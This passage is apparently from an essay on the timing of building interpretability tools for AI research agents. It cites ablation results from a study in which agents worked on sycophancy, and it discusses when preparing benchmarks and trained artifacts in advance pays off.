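Researchers could measure s, the crucial unknown, by giving each new model the same interpretability tasks with and without the guide. If the difference disappears within a generation or two, waiting was right for that kind of tool. The Claude 3.7 experience is too old to settle this. In the nearest recent evidence, Chen and colleagues removed parts of their set-up one at a time while agents worked on sycophancy. Without the literature survey, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, and without the shared forum it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet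 access had no detectable effect. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that written preparation still helps current agents. Other agents wrote the survey at the start of the project, so people didn't have to prepare it months in advance.

The case for waiting is weaker for hand-checked benchmarks and large trained artifacts, because agents can't yet supply the human judgement or the computation. These are also the tools most likely to steer later work. Someone who prepares them now could limit that effect by covering several models and, as Chen and colleagues did in their main runs, several measures of the same failure.
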